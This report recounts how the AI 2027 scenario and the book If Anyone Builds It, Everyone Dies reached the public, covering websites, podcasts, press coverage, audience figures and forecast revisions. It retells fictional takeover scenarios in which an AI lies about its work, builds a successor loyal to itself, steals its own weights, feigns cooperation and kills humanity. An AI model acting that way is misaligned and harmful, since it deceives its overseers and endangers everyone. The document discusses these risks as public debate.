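# How AI 2027 and "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" reached the public

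## The two works and how an audience is counted

*AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are two accounts of how artificial intelligence could bring about the end of humanity. Both appeared in 2025 and found large audiences outside their field. *AI 2027* is a story, free to read online, that starts in mid-2025, moves forward a few months at a time and splits into two endings. The book is an argument for general readers that includes a story as an illustration and demands that the whole world stop developing such AI.

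Both works are about the dangers of superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Alignment is the problem of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend, and a system with other goals is misaligned. If a misaligned system became capable enough, it, rather than people, might end up controlling what happens to the world, an outcome known as AI takeover. Philosophers and computer scientists had been writing books about this risk for general readers since at least 2014, and in 2023 hundreds of prominent figures in AI signed an open letter warning of a serious risk of extinction.

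### AI 2027

AI 2027 grew out of "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post in which Daniel Kokotajlo guessed at the next five years of AI. The blogger Scott Alexander (2025), in *Introducing AI 2027*, judged that the post had held up remarkably well, though it got some details wrong, such as a rise in AI-written propaganda that hadn't appeared. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hired Kokotajlo a year after the post. He broke with the company publicly in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, to produce the sequel.

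Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, wrote a first draft in early 2024. Thomas Larsen joined him and Kokotajlo around the middle of that year, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security. Alexander volunteered from October and rewrote several drafts to make them livelier. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk research, that Alexander had spent less time on the project than anyone else and had probably contributed a great deal to its success. The group published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people.

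*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for the leading developers. By early 2026, OpenBrain's AI agents are making its research on better algorithms about 50% faster. In early 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the race between the two countries tightens. By September, 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 are making a year of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at tasks and mostly failed to distinguish honest claims from those that only looked honest. Company researchers gather evidence of this, someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to continue.

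The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee continues development, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself. The successor wins the American government's trust, and in 2029 it and its Chinese counterpart, also misaligned, arrange what everyone takes for a peace deal. By 2030 the robot economy no longer needs people, and the two systems, now merged, kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. At first the company only cuts the links between the copies of Agent-4, but it shuts the system down after researchers catch it lying about its work. A larger team of safety researchers then builds replacements that are weaker at first and whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in charge, but only a small group of executives and officials. The authors thought the race ending was more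 likely. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried for some time to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but could not come up with one that seemed realistic.

The title makes the date look firmer than it was. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year (the mode) for AI to reach this level, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. A forecaster can give 2027 more weight than any other year and still think the event will more likely than not come afterwards. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, and Alexander suggested reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning faster than about four in five of the futures the team thought possible. In November 2025 the authors added a note on this to the *AI 2027* website to prevent misunderstandings. They have revised their dates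 more than once since publication.

### The book

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had shared this worry for much longer. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit of which Soares is president. From 2000 until about 2022, the institute mainly did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. After losing hope, it turned to warning people that the race to build such AI was heading for disaster. Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that in April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve alignment. Little, Brown and Company published their book, which has about 60,000 words, on 16 September 2025.

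Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They say this is not hyperbole. They give no year for it and spend little time on how soon such a system might arrive.

As Kraus summarises it, the reasoning starts from how engineers make AI models. They set up a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than writing it line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers how the model will behave. Training a model to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to act as though it wants things, much as a chess program acts as though it wants to win. Those wants may differ from what its makers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured humans who survived and reproduced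 but produced humans who crave ice cream. A superintelligence with strange aims would have little reason to keep people around, and it would win any conflict with them because it could think thousands of times faster, copy itself in minutes and invent technologies that no human can anticipate. Engineers also could not count on learning from their mistakes. Faults in a space probe often show up only after launch, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the faults in a superintelligence to show up when it is too late to correct them.

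Three chapters then tell the story of an AI called Sable, which steals its own weights, gets access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and covers the planet with power plants and solar panels. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one possible route to extinction, so doubts about Sable's run of luck don't refute the argument in the other chapters. In AI 2027 the sequence of events is itself the claim, so an implausible step is a flaw in the forecast. Its authors knew that any particular detail was unlikely to come true. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the specific goals that their fictional AI develops.

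The two works also differ on what should be done. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty under which governments would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend neither of the endings in AI 2027 as a plan, though they prefer the decision to slow down.

### What the authors wanted from publicity

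*AI 2027* states predictive accuracy as its goal, asks readers to debate and counter its scenario, and promises thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. Lifland explained that many people talked about AI takeover, but hardly anyone had worked through what it would look like. A concrete scenario gives others something to start from, even if they only object that a certain step would never happen.

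The AI 2027 team also wanted readers and made choices with them in mind. Lifland called scenarios a good medium for a wide audience because a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument and people are more likely to finish it. The team wrote a second ending partly because they feared that a single one would make them look more confident than they were. Alexander went on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast hoping that his own celebrity would make people listen to Kokotajlo, and compared himself to a Hollywood actor sitting beside an expert on famine.

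MIRI's July 2025 newsletter, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the book as the institute's "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public". In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, the announcement he posted that spring, Soares wrote that many people were worried about AI but also about sounding alarmist. He hoped a professionally published book would overcome that reluctance and bring the conversation into the mainstream.

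In a year-end appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) wrote that the costs of producing and promoting the book had "far exceeded any income" from it. The institute put its total spending for 2025 at about $7.1 million, including the book. It saw the book and its media coverage as ways to help the world understand the danger and respond adequately, not as ways to make money. By that standard, high sales are at best an early sign of success. The same is true of a high visitor count for AI 2027 if the AI Futures Project wanted informed disagreement.

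### What the figures count

Reach is the number of people who encountered a work or an adaptation of it. Nobody can observe that number directly, but there are a few substitutes for it, each based on something a machine or a shop can log.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visitor | Browsers or devices that opened a page | Whether anyone read it; one person with a phone and a laptop can count twice | The site's owner |
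| View | One counted playback of a video | Repeat viewers, and the many who stop before the end | The platform, publicly, beside the video |
| Watch hours | Total time all viewers spent on a video | How that time divides among them | The channel's owner, who chooses whether to publish it |
| Podcast download | An app's or browser's request for the audio file | Whether anyone pressed play; apps can fetch new episodes automatically | The podcast's publisher, if at all |
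| Printed copy sold | In BookScan, sales at US retailers that report to the research firm Circana | E-books, audiobooks, sales abroad, and whether the buyer opened it | Circana, to its subscribers |
| Bestseller rank | A title's place against its competitors, usually in one week | How many copies it sold | The newspaper or retailer that runs the list |

Watch hours are the most informative of these measures for video because, together with views, they give the average viewing time. A film with 100,000 views and 20,000 watch hours was watched for an average of 12 minutes per view (20,000 × 60 ÷ 100,000). The average can still mislead, because some viewers watching to the end and others leaving in the first minute may produce the same figure as everyone stopping halfway.

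Printed sales look firmer because somebody paid for each copy, but BookScan's figures leave out audiobook listeners, and the book made the year-end list of the audiobook seller Audible. Ranks are weaker evidence because they depend on what else is on sale. Soares passed on to his readers the estimate that 10,000 preorders would give a good chance of a place on the bestseller list, "depending on the competition", and that 20,000 would be a big deal. He explained that preorders all count towards the first week's sales, so orders that supporters placed over four months could land in a single week. He was addressing the forum LessWrong, whose regulars he expected to know most of the book's content already. A high first-week rank may therefore reflect an organised following as much as a new public. It can also bring in new readers, which is why Soares wanted it, because a place on the list affects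 how many people go on to read a book.

The larger difficulty is that, apart from BookScan, the newspaper lists and the view counts on public videos, most of the figures come from organisations that made or promoted the material. A few weeks after the launch, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a blog post thanking supporters and answering critics, said that almost a million people had visited the site and 166,000 had watched the Patel interview. Anyone can check the second number against the counter on the video, but the first rests on the project's own records. The post also treats counts of devices or playbacks as counts of people.

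MIRI similarly wrote that "millions" had viewed interviews and appearances with the book's authors. That total covers many programmes, and a person who watched three of them may be counted three times. The claim also appeared in an appeal to raise $6 million, where a large audience is a reason to give. The numbers may be accurate, but they are best read as upper limits on the number of separate people. Adding a website's visitors to a film's views and a podcast's downloads yields no meaningful total. The audiences of the two works cannot simply be added together either, because some of the earliest readers were probably the same people. Both works came out of the same small community. Larsen once did research at MIRI, and the programmer Oliver Habryka worked on both websites.

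Counts of visitors, views and copies measure reach, not whether either work changed minds. A person can watch a whole film about AI 2027 and think it nonsense, or buy the book because they already agreed with it. To measure persuasion, someone would have to ask the same people what they believed before and after.

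## The launch of AI 2027 on its website and on long podcasts

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 on its own dedicated website. Readers could also download a PDF or listen to an audio version, but the team recommended the website. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Oliver Habryka, Rafe Kennedy and Raymond Arnold of Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, designed and built the site. Lightcone also runs LessWrong, the forum where Soares asked for preorders of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

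### The website

The story runs down one long page under dated headings. A panel beside it shows statistics for the month the reader has scrolled to. Readers can open a box explaining that 50% faster research means the company makes a week and a half's progress in a week. Footnotes and separate research pages on the site hold the forecasts behind the figures, so sceptics can find the arithmetic there and other readers can skip it. When the committee meets to decide about Agent-4, the reader chooses which ending to follow.

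The panel soon became familiar enough that people joked about it. Someone put a dancing anime girl in front of it, and a San Francisco bar showed the result at an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental work a person can. In their thank-you post, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the team joked that this was what they had wanted all along.

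The AI Futures Project credits Alexander with the fun parts of the text and his four co-authors with the boring ones. Hundreds of people read drafts. Those who agreed to be named included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry's promises. Congressional staff, journalists and researchers from the leading AI companies had taken part in the tabletop exercises. So by launch day many people who talk about AI for a living already knew the scenario, though there is no record of how many passed it on.

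It is hard to tell how much the design mattered. In *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, Habryka (2025) gave his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, about 30% of the credit for the scenario's impact, and gave Alexander and the AI Futures Project the other 70%. He argued that the design and branding greatly increased the scenario's reach and that no other team could have done the job as well. As evidence, Lightcone pointed to the many groups that had since asked it for similar websites. Those requests suggest that people in the field admired the site, but not how many readers a plainer page would have lost. Habryka was also appealing for the roughly $2 million that Lightcone needed to get through 2026, but he added, against his interest as a fundraiser, that he thought the scenario's timelines were too short and that it was not obvious all the attention had done good.

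### Launch day and the weeks after

On 3 April, Alexander announced the scenario on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in a post called *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He admitted there that the team had kept the story centred on 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. He also summarised the plot in one paragraph and linked to the website and to a three-hour interview that Dwarkesh Patel, a technology podcaster, had recorded with him and Kokotajlo. Kevin Roose wrote about the scenario in *The New York Times* the same day.

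Over the next few weeks the team accepted a wide range of invitations. Kokotajlo went on *Hard Fork*, the technology podcast of *The New York Times*, and on the show of Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster. He and Lifland talked to *Lawfare*, which covers national security law. Team members spoke at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI, Kokotajlo's former employer. These audiences have little in common politically, and probably few of their members read LessWrong regularly.

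Alexander kept working on the publicity, telling Astral Codex Ten readers that he had been helping with the project's blog and would probably move most of his AI writing there for a while. Much of the blog answered critics. One critic, the host of the YouTube channel *AI Explained*, thought that AI 2027 underestimated the gap between doing well on coding tests and doing a programmer's job. Lifland replied in the video's comments that the forecast of dates allowed for such gaps, and the host answered that it did not address two of his four concerns. Another critic, Peter Johnson, complained that one of the models behind the dates assumed such a steep trend that it would predict AGI within a few years even if progress had started from "a sloth with an abacus". The team admitted that they had built the trend into the model in a quick, crude way, but they still thought the trend was a real possibility.

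The website offered critics $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. Diego Basch bet the team $100 at even odds that AI would not reach their "superhuman coder" stage by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet $800 against $100 that AI 2027 would be judged less accurate in April 2028 than Kokotajlo's 2021 post.

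A writer called Yitzi produced an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the decisive advances until the next decade. The team replied that this could well happen. If each of those shocks had a 30% chance, none would be likely enough to include in a story about the most probable course of events, but the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, assuming they are independent. This is one reason the team's median forecasts were later than 2027.

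The team had asked for informed disagreement, and these replies, bets and rewrites are closer to that than any visitor count is. But they came from a small group, several of whom already wrote about AI.

### How many people visited

The group's own early count was almost a million visitors. Later in 2025, Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Kokotajlo for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. She mentioned "something like a million people" and was sure the total had grown a lot since. She was probably repeating the group's number, so her figure doesn't independently confirm it.

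In Habryka's December appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure gave a larger total, writing that people had viewed AI 2027 more than 9 million times. A view usually means one page load, and one visitor can load several pages. Similarweb (2025), which estimates website traffic, put the average visit to the site in October at 2.29 pages. If Habryka was counting page loads and that rate held all year, 9 million views would amount to about 4 million visits. The number of separate people was therefore probably well below 9 million.

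In October, Similarweb ranked the AI 2027 site 65,045th in the world, between the websites of 80,000 Hours, which had an estimated 988,000 visits that month, and the research group Epoch AI, which had about 410,000. Rank does not follow visits exactly, but AI 2027 was probably still getting several hundred thousand visits a month half a year after its launch, which is unusual for a long report about the future of AI. The AI Futures Project's own website, which describes the group and its work, had about 73,500 visits in October.

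Habryka said his best estimate was that around 100 million people had read or watched something about the scenario second-hand. The two most popular videos had about 9 million and 4 million views. Even if no one watched both, articles, social media posts and smaller videos would have to have reached 87 million other people. The figure is better treated as a guess than as a measurement.

The average visit in October lasted an estimated 2 minutes and 45 seconds. At 250 words a minute, a visitor could read fewer than 700 words in that time, which is not enough to get past the part of the story set in 2025. Reading to one of the endings takes at least 40 minutes. If the estimate is right, at most about 7% of visits can have lasted that long, because 7% of visits at 40 minutes each would produce that average even if everyone else left immediately. Out of a million visits, that would be at most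 about 70,000 readings in a single sitting.

The true share in April may have been higher, since people who followed a link from a blog they trusted were perhaps keener than those who came in October. Others may have read the story over several days, or used the PDF or the audio, which visit length doesn't capture. Almost everything before the choice of ending is on one page, so a person could read for half an hour and still be counted in the roughly 49% of visits that ended after a single page. That figure is therefore probably not a bad sign for the site, though on most websites it would suggest that half the visitors lost interest immediately.

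Most visitors, then, saw only the site and perhaps the opening of the story. Some probably learned the rest from a podcast, where the authors could explain it.

### Dwarkesh Patel

Patel interviews researchers, historians and company founders at length. In an undated update on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that "hundreds of thousands of people" learned about his advertisers through the show. The episode with Alexander and Kokotajlo, *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025), runs 3 hours and 4 minutes, according to a podcast directory.

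By mid-2026 Glasp, a site that collects summaries of videos, showed 333,200 views for the YouTube version of the interview, twice the 166,000 that the team had reported a few weeks after the launch. Neither number includes people who listened in a podcast app. If all 166,000 early viewers had visited the website, they would have made up about a sixth of its first million visitors. Most visitors must therefore have come some other way, unless the audio audience was several times larger than the video one.

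In his description of the episode, *AI 2027: month-by-month model of intelligence explosion*, Patel wrote that he "came in skeptical" and learned a great deal from trying his objections on his guests. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems that speed up the research further. Patel kept asking what would slow this down. Alexander suggested a drinking game to his readers, with a sip whenever Patel brought up a bottleneck and a shot whenever Kokotajlo replied that his model already included it.

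The chapter list Patel published with the episode shows how long each topic took. The debate about whether an intelligence explosion would happen takes 25 minutes, and the discussion of whether a superintelligence could transform science takes 27. The chapter on misalignment, the reason people die in the race ending, lasts less than 12 minutes, although the subject may well come up elsewhere, such as in the 8 minutes on where the story divides. The chapter on whether governments should take over the companies lasts nearly 19 minutes. In the last half hour, Alexander gives advice on blogging.

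So Patel tested the forecast's speed much harder than its claim that the AI systems would have the wrong goals. That was a sensible use of the time, since the dates were the new part of AI 2027 and people had argued about misalignment for years. But the two claims are separate, so a listener could finish the episode convinced that research would speed up dramatically and still be undecided about whether the result would kill anyone.

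In three hours, Patel had time to raise an objection, hear the reply, doubt it and ask again, while a newspaper article usually has room for only one objection and one reply. Alexander later worried that he had been a third wheel, and he thought the exchanges between the other two men were the best part.

### Ross Douthat

The second interview reached people who would not normally choose to listen to three hours on AI research. Douthat, a conservative opinion columnist who mostly writes about politics and religion, interviewed Kokotajlo on 15 May for *Interesting Times*, his podcast at *The New York Times* (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). The show had had little time to build its own audience. A week later, the New York Times' *A Conversation With Vice President Vance* (2025), an episode of the paper's daily news podcast, still introduced it as new. But the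 *Times* published the interview as audio, video and an edited transcript of more than 20 pages, so Douthat's readers could come across it without listening to podcasts. Because it came out in several formats, no single figure covers everyone who heard, watched or read it.

The headline was "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", and the line below it was "Losing your job may be the best-case scenario". Kokotajlo was more cautious. As soon as Douthat turned to the forecast, Kokotajlo interrupted to say that the future was very hard to predict, that this was only one scenario, and that things could go faster or slower. When he said his current guess was "more like 2028 instead of 2027", Douthat joked that an extra year of human civilisation was very exciting.

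The headline gets more than the year wrong. In the scenario, AI systems take over programming and then AI research in 2027, but they don't dominate anyone at that point. Kokotajlo explained to Douthat that in the race ending, the misaligned systems keep pretending until they have enough physical power to stop, and only then kill everyone. He also described the slowdown ending. Someone who saw only the headline would have come away with a firm date for the wrong event, though anyone who listened for five minutes would have heard the date corrected.

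Douthat had just watched a video of advanced robots struggling to open a refrigerator, and he asked how they were supposed to replace plumbers. Kokotajlo answered that superintelligent systems would design better robots far faster than human engineers could. Douthat accepted this for the sake of argument but pointed out that a factory still needs land and supplies, which people control. Based on his experience writing about zoning rules, he would bet that it would take five to ten years to get from a good design to large numbers of factories.

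Kokotajlo called that reasonable but expected it to go much faster. He asked Douthat to imagine a president whose AI advisers promise to transform the economy in one year if he removes the regulations, and in ten if he doesn't, while China faces the same choice. In AI 2027, the government responds by creating special economic zones with no red tape. Douthat restated the claim as a bet that the promise of trillions of dollars would outweigh the crowds of workers protesting outside the gates, and Kokotajlo agreed that this was their guess.

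That exchange showed how a long conversation can, within a few minutes, turn a claim about robots into one about how politicians behave under pressure, a subject Douthat's listeners could judge for themselves. It also showed that the later part of the scenario depends on political guesses as well as trends in computing.

Douthat also asked whether chatbots' tendency to make things up might limit progress. Kokotajlo thought most of these errors were simple mistakes, and reserved "lies" for cases where there was evidence that the system knew a statement was false. He found such cases almost encouraging, because they gave companies a couple of years to work on a small version of the problem. Douthat doubted that governments would regulate a danger they had not yet experienced. Kokotajlo agreed that people learn best from disasters, but said it would be too late to learn from this one after it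 happened.

Douthat also said that he had about two hours of dark thoughts after reading AI 2027, then put it aside when his work and his children took over. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), an interview in Rome released on 21 May, Vice President JD Vance said that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on" but had not listened to that podcast. The show therefore publicized Vance's reading of AI 2027 but had not explained the scenario to him.

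### Luisa Rodriguez

Subscribers to the 80,000 Hours podcast, where Rodriguez's interview appeared, were probably already worried about AI and had likely heard the basic argument before. 80,000 Hours advises people who want careers that help with the world's biggest problems, and it counts the risks of AI among the most pressing.

By the time of the interview, Rodriguez's colleagues had made a film about AI 2027, and she played its soundtrack before the conversation. She told listeners who had already read the scenario or seen the film to skip ahead to about 35 minutes and 40 seconds. Rodriguez could assume that her audience knew the plot, whereas Patel and Douthat each had to go through it step by step with their guest before they could argue about it. Downloads of this episode are also harder to interpret, because a listener may have heard only the soundtrack, only the interview, or both.

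The producers opened the episode with a clip about power. In it, Kokotajlo describes a future in which one to five companies each run one to three AI systems, with a million copies of each. He says that if copies with the same values are counted as one mind, about ten minds decide almost everything. Nobody currently chooses those values, because alignment is unsolved.

Douthat had suggested that even an AI that obeyed its owners would put a small group of experts and politicians in charge. Kokotajlo thought it was worse, because the power would go to whoever owned the systems, which for now meant the heads of a few companies. He hoped for something like the American army, which is strong enough to rule the country but answers to elected institutions.

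The slowdown ending leaves this problem unsolved. Headlines about extinction or domination omit it, but Patel, Douthat and Rodriguez all discussed it, so their listeners learned that the authors also had serious objections to the happier ending.

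## How newspapers and magazines covered AI 2027

Podcast listeners could hear Kokotajlo correct the date himself, but newspaper and magazine readers relied on journalists to pick a few points from a 71-page document and decide how to present them. Some journalists treated AI 2027 as a forecast to test, while others wrote mainly about the sort of people who believed it. Few readers learned how unsure the authors were about the year in the title.

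### The first week

Kevin Roose's launch-day article in The New York Times was probably the most influential coverage, since other writers borrowed from it. Roose had visited Kokotajlo and Lifland at their Berkeley office the week before. He opened with Chinese spies and deceitful AI models, as if reporting from 2027, and then explained that a nonprofit had imagined the scenario. He called it "rigorously researched science fiction", which he meant fairly kindly. The Star reprinted the article in Malaysia the day after the launch as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025).

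Roose's outside expert, Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research lab in Seattle, said that the forecast did not seem grounded in scientific evidence or in how AI was developing. *AI 2027* concedes part of this. Its forecast up to the end of 2026 mostly extends past trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It considers the rest much less solid, because from then on AI systems speed up the research that produces them. Roose also had doubts about this later part. He agreed that powerful AI was coming soon, but he wasn't convinced that a superhuman programmer would automatically pick up the other skills that general intelligence requires.

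Roose wrote that the authors expected AI to surpass human intelligence in the next two to three years. That was true of Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was then 2028, but Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo was partly responsible for the error, since he had told Roose that AI systems would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so" and had gone through the milestones at a whiteboard, giving a date for each. *AI 2027* had stated from the start that the team's medians were later than the story's dates, but it did so in the first footnote.

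Roose also wrote that the scenario ends in late 2027 with Agent-4 threatening to go rogue. AI 2027 splits into two endings at roughly that point, and his article described neither. It instead included Kokotajlo's answer to a question about life in 2030. Kokotajlo said that if things went well, most people might live much as before, near zones full of robot factories, and that if they didn't, "Maybe the sky would be filled with pollution, and the people would be dead?"

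The article soon spread beyond Malaysia. On 4 April, the Chinese news sites Sina Finance and The Paper carried a piece under the headline claim that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027. It repeated Farhadi's criticism and Roose's report that Kokotajlo had, a year earlier, put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. The piece also included a timeline of the scenario that left out every event involving China, including the theft of the model and the race between the United States and China. Nobody outside those sites knows whether the writer, an editor or an official made the cuts.

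Fortune (2025) mentioned Kokotajlo and Alexander the same day, in an article about Google's view that AGI was plausible by 2030. The article also mentioned the heads of the leading AI companies. One of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, expected AI to surpass people at almost everything within two or three years, so AI 2027's date looked almost ordinary by comparison.

The harshest of the early articles was Brian Chau's "Apocalyptic Predictions About AI Aren't Based in Reality", published on 10 April in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. Chau called AI 2027 a "marketing project" of a rich network of activists who wanted heavy regulation, and he twice compared it to mental illness. He also argued that research gets harder as a field matures, which was the strongest objection in any of these articles.

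Chau argued that progress in most fields follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. Chau supported this with an argument from the economist Robin Hanson about how much computing power a machine needs to do each task. Measured in powers of ten, most tasks fall in a broad middle range, and a few need far more or far less. If computing power grows tenfold every few years, each tenfold increase lets AI take over more tasks than the last until it passes the middle of the range, and fewer after that. Chau suspected that AI had already reached the hard part, where progress slows.

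*AI 2027* had addressed diminishing returns in an explanatory box. It accepts that research eventually runs into limits but argues that faster research reaches them sooner. If human researchers would reach a limit after five to ten years, AI systems that make research 100 times as fast would reach it after about 18 to 36 days, having made all the available progress. An S-curve is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion. The outcome depends on whether AI becomes good enough to speed up research before the curve flattens, and on how much further progress is possible beyond that point. Neither Chau nor *AI 2027* could settle this from past trends.

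Chau had less support for his claim that progress was already slowing. Three months later, a Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He also accused AI 2027 of presenting its scenario as inevitable, although it had said that the advances it placed in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times more slowly or more quickly.

### After the vice president mentioned it

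A second group of articles appeared around the time JD Vance said he had read the scenario. Kelsey Piper's *One chilling forecast of our AI future is getting wide attention* (2025), whose headline continued "How realistic is it?", came out in Vox two days later. Piper asked readers to imagine that the pace of the past few years would continue for a few more, then retold the story as something a company might decide to do later that year. This was closer to the scenario's own method than Roose's opening had been, because it presented the events as what would follow if a trend held.

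Gary Marcus, who had seen a little of the text in draft, put the same question in the title of a newsletter. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, he called the document a "scary and vivid manifesto" and remarked that its authors had spared no expense, with a domain name, fancy graphs and well-known names. Some passages reminded him of a thriller. Roose also thought AI 2027 read like fiction, but he considered that a good way to present a forecast, while Marcus saw it as a reason for suspicion.

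Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (3 June 2025) opened with the idea that bold claims are the best way to attract attention in technology, and gave Kokotajlo as the example. The British magazine contrasted AI 2027 with a paper arguing that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity or the internet, and judged AI far more unknowable than a normal technology. It described the scenario as a choose-your-own-adventure story, which let readers know that it had more than one ending.

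The Week ran a digest of other publications' columns under the headline "Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?" Like the headline on Douthat's interview, it tied 2027 to the wrong event. In AI 2027, the killing comes in mid-2030, and only in one of the endings. Chau, though hostile, had quoted the passage that gives the right year.

Fortune returned to the subject on 26 June with "Why this former OpenAI researcher thinks it's time to start gaming out AI's future", which focused on the team's tabletop exercises. Just as an army can rehearse a war it doesn't expect, someone who doubts the scenario's date can still find it useful as an exercise.

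Matteo Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, published in The Atlantic on 21 August 2025, described how the mood had darkened among "doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. AI 2027 was one of several examples, along with the forthcoming book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Wong called the scenario "at once fastidious and fan-fictional". He also thought it a more persuasive kind of warning than the open letters of 2023, because lengthy reports with data, appendices and footnotes are harder to dismiss than brief statements.

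Wong spoke to more outside experts than the other writers. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, told him that companies unable to prove weak systems safe could not expect much stronger ones to be safe. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and Mozilla fellow, said that self-improving models that "somehow attain consciousness" did not fit how these systems work. She thought a model in a hospital or a school was dangerous because of its shortcomings. Her point about consciousness does not refute AI 2027, because Agent-4 causes trouble through the goals its training gave it, whether or not it is conscious. Her other point concerns which dangers to prioritize, which a forecast about 2027 does not settle.

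Wong's own reason for eventually taking the doomers seriously was that a tiny number of people were shaping the technology with very little public oversight. The slowdown ending of AI 2027 leaves a similar worry unresolved, though Wong didn't describe that ending.

He also reported, in half a sentence, that Kokotajlo and Lifland had already pushed back their dates for superintelligence. The paragraph was about how the newly released GPT-5 could not reliably count the letter B in "blueberry". Less than five months later, a similar revision made headlines in several countries.

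### Postponing the end of the world

On 31 December 2025, the authors published a new model for forecasting AI progress, which gave later dates than the scenario. A series of articles followed in January. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Daily Mirror's was "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) said that a "Leading AI Doomsayer" was rethinking when humanity would end.

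The business magazine Inc. went furthest, saying that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027, several months before Agent-4 exists in the scenario. The claim opened Leila Sheridan's (2026) article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*. Sheridan wrote that the authors were now "going back on their predictions" and that Kokotajlo forecast superintelligence for 2034. She quoted two sceptics, Marcus and Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*. Murray thought that AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like this to happen. By then, the note explaining that 2027 had only been the most likely year had been on the AI 2027 website for more than a month.

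In its headline, The Independent quoted an expert warning "in 'doom timeline'" that AI "could be last technology humanity ever builds". The expert was Fazl Barez of Oxford University, and according to the newspaper's summary, his warning was conditional on inadequate safety measures. Someone who read only the headline would probably have thought he wrote the timeline.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead published a correction on 27 January, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It records how Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts had changed.

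| When they gave the estimate | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

If a year given without a month is counted as the middle of that year, as the authors count it, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between publication and January 2026. Lifland's moved by three and a half, back to roughly where it had been in mid-2024, before he and his colleagues had finished the scenario. Inc. presented a seven-year jump, from 2027 to 2034.

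The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and The Washington Post had compared 2027, the most likely year in the old forecast, with the date the new model gives when every assumption has its middle value. Much of the difference comes from comparing these two kinds of estimate, so part of the apparent delay would have appeared even if nobody had changed their mind. The four papers also treated the date on the new model's website as Kokotajlo's view, though at that time it used Lifland's assumptions.

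The authors accepted some responsibility, admitting that they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently and that people other than journalists had been confused too. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's assumptions first. The title had caused more confusion than any default setting, because readers saw "2027" even if they missed a footnote about medians.

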